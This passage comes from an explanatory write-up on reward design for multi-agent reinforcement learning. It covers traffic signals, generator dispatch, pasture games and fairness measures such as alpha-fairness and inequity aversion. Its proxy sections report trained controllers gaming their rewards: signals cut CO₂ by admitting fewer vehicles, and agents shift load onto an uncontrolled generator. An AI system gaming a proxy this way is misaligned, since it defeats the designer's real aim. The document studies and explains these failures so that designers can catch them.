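Efficiency and emissions hardly compete on this network. The controller trained on emissions even produced 1% more CO₂ than the one trained on efficiency, a difference too small to mean much when each figure comes from a single training run. Safety competes with efficiency much more. The controller trained on safety reduced the weighted penalty for queues and near-collisions from 0.384 to 0.169. Queues grew, so the improvement came from fewer near-collisions, but the network served fewer than half as many vehicles as under the efficiency objective. On a network of three signals in Bullhead City, Arizona, the same safety weights barely affected efficiency. Travel time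 rose from 133.3 to 134.3 seconds, and the number of vehicles served fell from 4,216 to 4,193. A designer therefore can't reuse weights on another network without measuring their effect again.

In Ingolstadt, a limit on near-collisions would probably have been a better choice for safety than a large weight on them. The weight kept rewarding further reductions, no matter how many vehicles the signals held back to achieve them.

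### When one metric swamps the others

A weighted sum can be flawed before training starts if its metrics have different scales. In the beach problem with 50 agents, capacity reaches about 4.4 and mixture only about 0.45. If the designer adds them without rescaling, the outcome with the highest total has a capacity of 4.41 and a mixture of 0.325, which are the highest capacity and the lowest mixture among the Pareto-optimal outcomes listed. After rescaling, the outcome with the highest total has a capacity of 4.16 and a mixture of 0.447, which is 6% less capacity and 38% more mixture. If the chosen outcome has one metric at its best and another at its worst, that is a sign that the designer should check the scales.

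Rescaling also affects how much of one metric offsets a unit of another, even when the weights are equal. Mannion and colleagues rescaled each type of reward by its own range. With 50 agents, equal weights made one unit of mixture worth 9.6 units of capacity under the team reward, but only 6.3 under the difference reward, so the two groups of agents were pursuing slightly different goals. This doesn't explain the difference reward's lead, because it also scored highest when the researchers judged every group on the team reward's scale. A designer can avoid the problem by rescaling the system's metrics once, before calculating any individual rewards.

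### When a proxy improves and the true aim gets worse

A metric often stands in for something the designer can't easily measure, and agents may improve it in ways the designer didn't intend.

Total CO₂ was a poor proxy for clean traffic in Al Rafi and colleagues' Ingolstadt test because the signals could reduce it by letting fewer vehicles through. The method they tested had to infer the hidden emissions objective from trial runs. It retrained the original controller using its estimated weights and kept the version with the best score. CO₂ fell from 222.5 to 174.7 kg and the overall score improved, but average travel time rose from 82.8 to 129.6 seconds and the number of vehicles served fell from 2,950 to 2,181. As a result, emissions per vehicle served rose by 6%.

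None of the four objectives includes the number of vehicles served. Even the controller trained on efficiency served 9% fewer vehicles than the original controller, although its travel times and queues were better. Designers can catch this kind of failure by tracking at least one metric outside the reward and dividing totals such as emissions by the amount of work done.

*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found similar trade-offs at a simulated junction. Rewards based on one measure of congestion reduced travel time but lowered throughput, raised emissions or made the results unstable. A reward for keeping vehicles moving gave the highest throughput, the shortest queues and the lowest emissions. Its travel times were competitive, and it had no weights to set by hand. The junction was isolated and had only two signal phases, so the result may not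 extend to a network.

### When congestion moves out of sight

Agents can also improve every metric they are responsible for by pushing the load somewhere else. Mannion and colleagues' second test made this possible. Nine agents each set the output of one electricity generator for every hour of a day, and a tenth generator, which no agent controlled, made up any shortfall. G combined fuel cost, emissions and a penalty for pushing the tenth generator beyond its limits. The local reward covered only the cost and emissions of an agent's own generator.

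| Reward | Fuel cost ($ million) | Emissions (100,000 lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Local reward | 4.11 | 28.83 |
| Team reward | 2.76 | 3.91 |
| Team reward, hint to run at low power | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Team reward, hint to run at high power | 2.72 | 3.68 |
| Difference reward | 2.66 | 3.33 |
| Central genetic algorithm | 2.52 | 3.10 |

Emissions were more than seven times as high under the local reward as under the team reward. An agent could reduce its own cost and emissions by generating less, but the tenth generator then had to supply the shortfall. The hint to run at low power also shifted load onto the tenth generator, and it too made both metrics worse. Among the learning agents, those trained with the difference reward again did best, because each agent's counterfactual included the tenth generator.

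In this system the displaced load is easy to find, because total output must equal demand plus transmission losses. A designer who adds up the nine agents' outputs can see how much the tenth generator must supply. It is harder to trace the missing vehicles at the retrained signals in Ingolstadt, which served 769 fewer vehicles in the hour even though the average queue fell slightly, from 1.4 to 1.3. Those vehicles may have been waiting outside the network or on roads that the queue metric didn't cover. To find out, the designer would have to count the vehicles that tried to enter, those that got in and those that left.

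## Making the outcome fair among agents

Even a G that combines the right metrics can ignore how the agents divide the gains. In the pasture, G is 80,000 however the 80 animals are divided, even if six agents graze none, so agents trained on the team reward or the difference reward have no reason to prefer an equal division. An unequal division may not matter to a company that owns all the agents, but it would matter to twenty shepherds, because six of them would earn nothing. It would also matter to a company's customers if each agent's reward measured the service that one customer received.

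### Measuring fairness

Total welfare is the sum of the agents' rewards, which in the pasture is G itself. A designer can instead judge outcomes by the reward of the worst-off agent, or by the sum of the logarithms of all the rewards, Σ log Lᵢ, in which doubling a poor agent's reward counts as much as doubling a rich one's. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) connects this sum to proportional fairness, an idea from telecommunications. An outcome is proportionally fair if, in a move to any other possible outcome, the agents' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less. Such an outcome always maximises the sum of logarithms.

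Two other common measures ignore the size of the rewards and consider only how equal they are:

Jain index = (Σ Lᵢ)² ÷ (N Σ Lᵢ²)

Gini coefficient = Σ Σ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| ÷ (2N Σ Lᵢ)

The Jain index is 1 when all rewards are equal. If k of the N agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it is k/N. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all rewards are equal and rises towards 1 as they become more unequal. The table compares four outcomes in the pasture. It gives the geometric mean instead of the sum of logarithms because both rank outcomes in the same order and the mean is easier to read.

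| Animals grazed | G | Worst-off agent | Geometric mean | Jain index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four each | 80,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Six by ten agents, two by ten | 80,000 | 2,000 | 3,464 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Six by thirteen, two by one, none by six | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Six each | 48,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The Jain index and the Gini coefficient both give overgrazing a perfect score, so a designer should never optimise either alone. The other two measures rank overgrazing differently against the second outcome, in which ten agents graze six and ten graze two. The worst-off agent does better when everyone overgrazes, but the geometric mean is higher in the second outcome.

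*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three properties that a fair welfare function should have. Efficiency means the function rises when one agent gains and no other agent loses. Impartiality means it doesn't matter which agent gets which reward. Equity means the function rises when reward moves from a richer agent to a poorer one. A plain sum of rewards satisfies efficiency and impartiality but not equity.

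One family of functions, α-fairness, runs from the plain sum to the worst-off agent:

Σ Lᵢ^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α), or Σ log Lᵢ when α = 1

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the α-fair welfare function gives total welfare when α = 0 and depends increasingly on the worst-off agent as α grows. The generalised Gini welfare function covers a similar range by ranking agents by reward and giving the lowest reward the largest weight. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the Gini function reduces to the worst-off agent's reward when that agent has all the weight.

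The sum of logarithms is minus infinity if even one agent has no reward. Designers usually prevent this by adding a constant to every reward, but the size of the constant affects the ranking. In the pasture, overgrazing ranks above the division with six idle agents when the constant is 1, but below it when the constant is 1,000.

### When fairness costs efficiency

Fairness does not reduce G in the single pasture, because the equal division is one of those that maximize G. In the nine-pasture game, fairness can reduce G by almost half. If the x herds on a pasture share its value of x exp(−x/4) equally, each receives exp(−x/4).

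| Arrangement of 100 herds | G | Worst-off herd | Geometric mean | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four on each of eight pastures, 68 on the ninth | 11.77 | 0.00000004 | 0.000007 | 0.32 |
| As even as possible | 6.22 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.99 |

The arrangement that maximizes G gives 32 herds 0.37 each and 68 almost nothing. The even spread maximizes both what the worst-off herd receives and the sum of logarithms, but it reduces G by 47%.

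Adjusting α produces an abrupt switch rather than a smooth compromise. As α rises from 0 to about 0.44, the best arrangement still sacrifices one pasture, though the other eight become more crowded and G falls to about 9.7. Just above that point, the even spread becomes best and G drops to 6.2.

### Taking turns

The conflict disappears if the herds take turns. The optimum in Mannion and colleagues' game sacrifices the central pasture. In each starting group of 25 herds, 17 go to the centre and the other eight spread over the outer pastures. Over 25 episodes, every herd can have eight good episodes and 17 bad ones. Each then averages 0.118 per episode, nearly twice the 0.062 it would average under the even spread, and G stays at 11.77. If the owners can pay each other, those with lucky herds could instead compensate the rest in every episode. Taking turns is more useful where payment makes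 no sense, as with waiting time at a junction.

This rotation can count as fair only if the designer measures fairness on rewards over time. In each episode, 68 herds get almost nothing, so a designer who scores every episode separately and averages the scores would reject it. The previous section described the same choice for competing metrics. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* applies the welfare function to the agents' expected returns and argues that averaging the welfare of separate outcomes does not ensure fairness. But expected returns can hide unfairness too. If one draw before the first episode decided which 32 herds would always get the good pastures, all 100 herds would have the same expected return. A designer should also check each agent's average return within individual runs.

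Equal totals are still not enough if waiting matters. Suppose four vehicles each cross a single-lane bridge 25 times. If they rotate, each waits three turns between crossings. If the first vehicle takes the first 25 turns, the second the next 25 and so on, the totals are the same, but the last vehicle waits 75 turns before its first crossing.

In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a game where n Q-learners, with n from two to ten, compete for one prize per episode. An agent that reaches the prize alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets 100/n, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The ideal is perfect alternation, where every agent wins exactly once in any n consecutive episodes. The usual fairness measure, the average agent's total reward divided by the highest agent's total, often exceeded 0.9.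 But the trained agents did worse than agents that moved at random on all six of the researchers' measures of turn-taking.

A companion paper, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), introduces a measure that runs six to twenty times faster than the earlier ones. It checks how regular the gaps between each agent's wins are and whether each agent wins its share of episodes. On one of the turn-taking measures, agents fell short of random play by 34% to 74% in the first paper and 7% to 35% in the second, so the size of the shortfall depends on the set-up. In both papers, totals can look fair when nobody is taking turns.

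These agents learned only from their own rewards, so they had no direct incentive to alternate. In the main version, they also couldn't observe who had won before. An agent needs some memory of past turns to know whether it should go next. But a full record grows with every episode, and Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work that keeps learning manageable by gradually discounting older allocations.

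### Penalties for inequality

Another approach builds a dislike of inequality into each agent's reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from behavioural economics:

Uᵢ = Lᵢ − [envy ÷ (N − 1)] Σ max(Lⱼ − Lᵢ, 0) − [guilt ÷ (N − 1)] Σ max(Lᵢ − Lⱼ, 0)

The designer sets two weights, envy and guilt. The envy weight scales the penalty an agent receives when others earn more than it does, and the guilt weight scales the penalty when it earns more than they do. Agents often collect rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less.

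Suppose everyone in the pasture grazes four animals and one agent adds a fifth. That agent gains 925 and ends up 985 ahead of each of the others, so a guilt weight of at least 0.94 removes the incentive to add the animal. But the penalties can't remove the bad equilibrium, in which every agent grazes six. All agents then earn the same, so no penalty applies. An agent that cut back alone would lose income and also fall behind the rest, so envy makes overgrazing more stable. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that guilt can sustain cooperation once enough agents cooperate.

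Their agents played Cleanup and Harvest, the river-cleaning and apple-regrowth games described earlier, and could also fine each other. A fine reduced the target's reward by 50 and the fining agent's by 1. In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had guilt, two of them learned to clean consistently. Envy didn't help there, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could keep the harvest sustainable by fining the others, although the fines used up much of the group's reward.

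Much of the benefit came from the penalty's timing. Agents received it immediately, so they could connect it with overpicking long before the damage appeared. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. They also found that agents with guilt were easy to exploit, so almost the whole group needed to have it.

### When agents differ in ability or need

The penalties apply to any difference in reward, even when no one has behaved badly. Suppose ten of the shepherds keep a breed that gains half as much value per animal. If everyone grazes four animals, these ten earn 2,000 each and the other ten earn 4,000, although all behave the same way. Now set the envy weight to 5, the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues. A low earner can shrink its penalty by grazing more, which raises its own income and lowers that of the high earners. Adding a fifth animal raises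 its income by about 460 but its total reward by about 1,840, so envy makes overgrazing four times as attractive.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, observed this kind of failure in trained agents. They used a version of Harvest in which five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Any agent could remove another from the game for 25 steps by zapping it. With the two penalties, the low earners fell behind, received large envy penalties and stopped moving. The high earners took the remaining apples. The researchers also tested social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' average differs from a target. With a target of equal rewards, the low earners zapped the high earners in particular, since this narrowed the reward gap.

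Demir and colleagues' main remedy is to judge each agent against its own range of rewards:

normalised reward = (present reward − lowest so far) ÷ (highest so far − lowest so far)

They illustrate it with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three, so the defector looks like the victim on the raw figures. On the normalised scale, the defector scores 1 and the cooperator 0, which matches how they behaved.

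The researchers also gave larger penalty weights to agents with more influence on the environment. Each agent could learn about others' rewards only from the agents it could see, which also passed on the reward information they had. The researchers compared the revised methods with the originals and with independent learners that had no social penalties, running ten trials of each.

In an unequal version of the coin game, independent learners took coins of both colours, and their average return fell to zero. The original penalties led to partial cooperation, while the revised ones led both agents to take only their own coins. In Harvest, the revised penalties kept both groups active, reduced zapping and gave higher returns than the originals. They also helped when the agents differed in ability, such as when five of the ten had a wider zap.

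The experiments tested the three changes together, so they do not show how much normalisation contributed. The researchers also set the penalty weights by hand for each type of agent. Another problem is that an agent's range depends on its past. In the pasture, an agent that once grazed six while the others grazed four has a highest reward of 5,820. If it now earns 4,000, the formula would treat it as deprived, while an agent that never earned more than 4,000 would appear to be doing as well as it can.

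Normalisation also leaves the agents' unequal starting points in place. The shepherds with the weaker breed would still earn half as much, and technical analysis can't settle whether that is fair. Equal shares can also fail when agents have different needs. If two jobs share twelve processors, and one needs ten to run while the other needs two, giving each job six leaves the first unable to start. In such cases, the designer should compare how fully each agent meets its need rather than how much it receives.

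### Training agents on a fair objective

A designer can also give every agent the same fair objective, without modeling individual feelings. Suppose all twenty pasture agents receive the sum of logarithms as a team reward, while ten graze six animals and ten graze two. An agent with two animals would raise the sum by 0.10 by adding a third, even though the pasture is already full and G would fall by 215. An agent with six could then raise the sum by another 0.12 by removing one, which restores G. Every pure equilibrium under this reward has exactly 80 animals, and no agent has fewer than three, whereas six agents could have none under the ordinary team reward.

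Xu and colleagues used a mixed version of this reward, in which each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus λ times the logarithms of the others'. With R again the reward for mutual cooperation, T a lone defector's and S the exploited cooperator's, cooperation in a two-agent dilemma is an equilibrium if

λ ≥ (log T − log R) ÷ (log R − log S)

All the rewards must be positive. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section has some negative rewards, so the designer has to add a constant to all of them. Adding 6 gives a threshold of 0.11, and adding 10 gives 0.18. Without logarithms, the threshold is 0.25 for any constant.

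They tested the objective in Cleanup with seven agents and episodes of 100 steps. With λ = 1, the group picked about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. Under the ordinary team reward, the group picked about 40, only two agents learned to pick apples, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. In a separate comparison of weights, λ = 0.7 gave the most apples and λ = 1 the fewest.

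The fair objective gave the agents a better signal because it divides each agent's contribution by that agent's expected return, which gives more weight to agents that are falling behind. It did not triple what the group could achieve, since the team reward already counts every apple and so scores a policy that picks 120 above one that picks 40. The agents trained on the team reward failed to find the better policy. The test also had little scarcity, since Xu and colleagues note that seven agents put too little pressure on the supply of apples.

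Their follow-up, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supports this reading. Xu and colleagues trained the team-reward agents with stronger algorithms that update one agent at a time. The fair versions then did only slightly better in Harvest and had a minimal advantage in total apples in Cleanup. But they distributed the apples more equally, and higher values of α mostly reduced the Gini coefficient further.

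Unlike the earlier method, the new one guarantees in theory that updates never worsen the fair objective and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the game in which all agents share that objective. As with any team reward, such an equilibrium can still be poor. The proof assumes positive rewards and agents that see the whole state. In practice, training became unstable when α was above 1, because the objective then depended mostly on the worst learners. If one of them explored badly, the updates for the whole group became erratic.

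### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, separated concern for others' rewards from concern for equality. Each agent maximises

uᵢ = (Σ wⱼ Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Rⱼ is agent j's return from the present step onwards and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The weights set how much the agent cares about each reward, its own included, and ρ sets how much it cares about equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and as ρ falls it moves towards the lowest return. With equal weights and ρ = 0.2, returns of 6 and 2 are worth only 3.57, while an equal split of the same total is worth 4. The formula uses returns instead of running totals, so agents respond to the inequality they can expect rather than to what has already happened.

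The main test was a two-agent version of Cleanup in which each attempt to clean failed half the time. After trying several settings, Wei and colleagues gave 30% of the weight to the agent's own return and 70% to the other's, with ρ = 0.2. The table shows averages over ten runs. In both equality columns, 1 means a perfectly even split and 0 means one agent got everything.

| Reward | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
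|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 |
| Team reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 |

Under the team reward, one agent did all the cleaning and the other picked nearly all the apples. This division of labour was unequal and inefficient. The group spent 28% of steps cleaning, compared with 30% under the combined reward, but earned far less. As in the seven-agent test, agents with the team reward could also have reached the better outcome, so the gap reflects how well they learned.

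When Wei and colleagues varied the settings separately, giving more weight to the other agent's return increased the amount of cleaning. But equality fell sharply when agents gave almost no weight to their own returns. Lowering ρ spread rewards and work more evenly but hardly changed the total amount of work.

The evidence from Harvest is weaker because it comes from one random seed. Two agents with the combined reward earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 under the team reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 under inequity aversion. The selfish agents had the most equal rewards, with an equality score of 0.99, because both depleted the apples at the same rate. In a five-agent version, varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, so concern for equality contributed little in this game.

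### In the system objective, in each reward or as a limit

Researchers disagree about where fairness belongs. Xu and colleagues favour putting it in G, arguing that penalties in individual rewards often depend on past events, which breaks the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to the next reward. Letting agents observe every agent's running total, as Hughes and colleagues do, answers this objection. But Demir and colleagues point out that agents in real systems often can't see what others earn.

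Who owns the agents matters more than either objection. A shepherd, unlike a company, has no reason to keep guilt in an agent, particularly since agents with guilt are easy to exploit. Individual penalties also don't guarantee a good overall result, as in the example of the equal but overgrazed pasture. Their main strength is giving each agent a quick signal when something is going wrong, which can help it learn even if the designer judges the outcome by another measure.

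When G includes fairness, the designer can still use the earlier methods for building individual rewards, including difference rewards. The designer must choose a welfare function, a zero point and a scale on which agents' rewards are comparable, and small changes to these choices can greatly alter the outcome. In the nine-pasture game, a slight increase in α reduced G by more than a third.

Xu and colleagues agree that limits, such as a maximum Gini coefficient, are easier to interpret, but object that they tend to suit only one kind of system. Limits also show how much a given level of fairness lowers G. In the single pasture, the designer can guarantee every agent any income up to 4,000 without lowering G, and no policy can guarantee more. In the nine-pasture game, a guarantee of 0.04 per herd in every episode reduces the best possible G to about 6.25. A higher guarantee of 0.1, applied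 to each herd's average over 25 episodes, leaves G at 11.77, because the herds can take turns.
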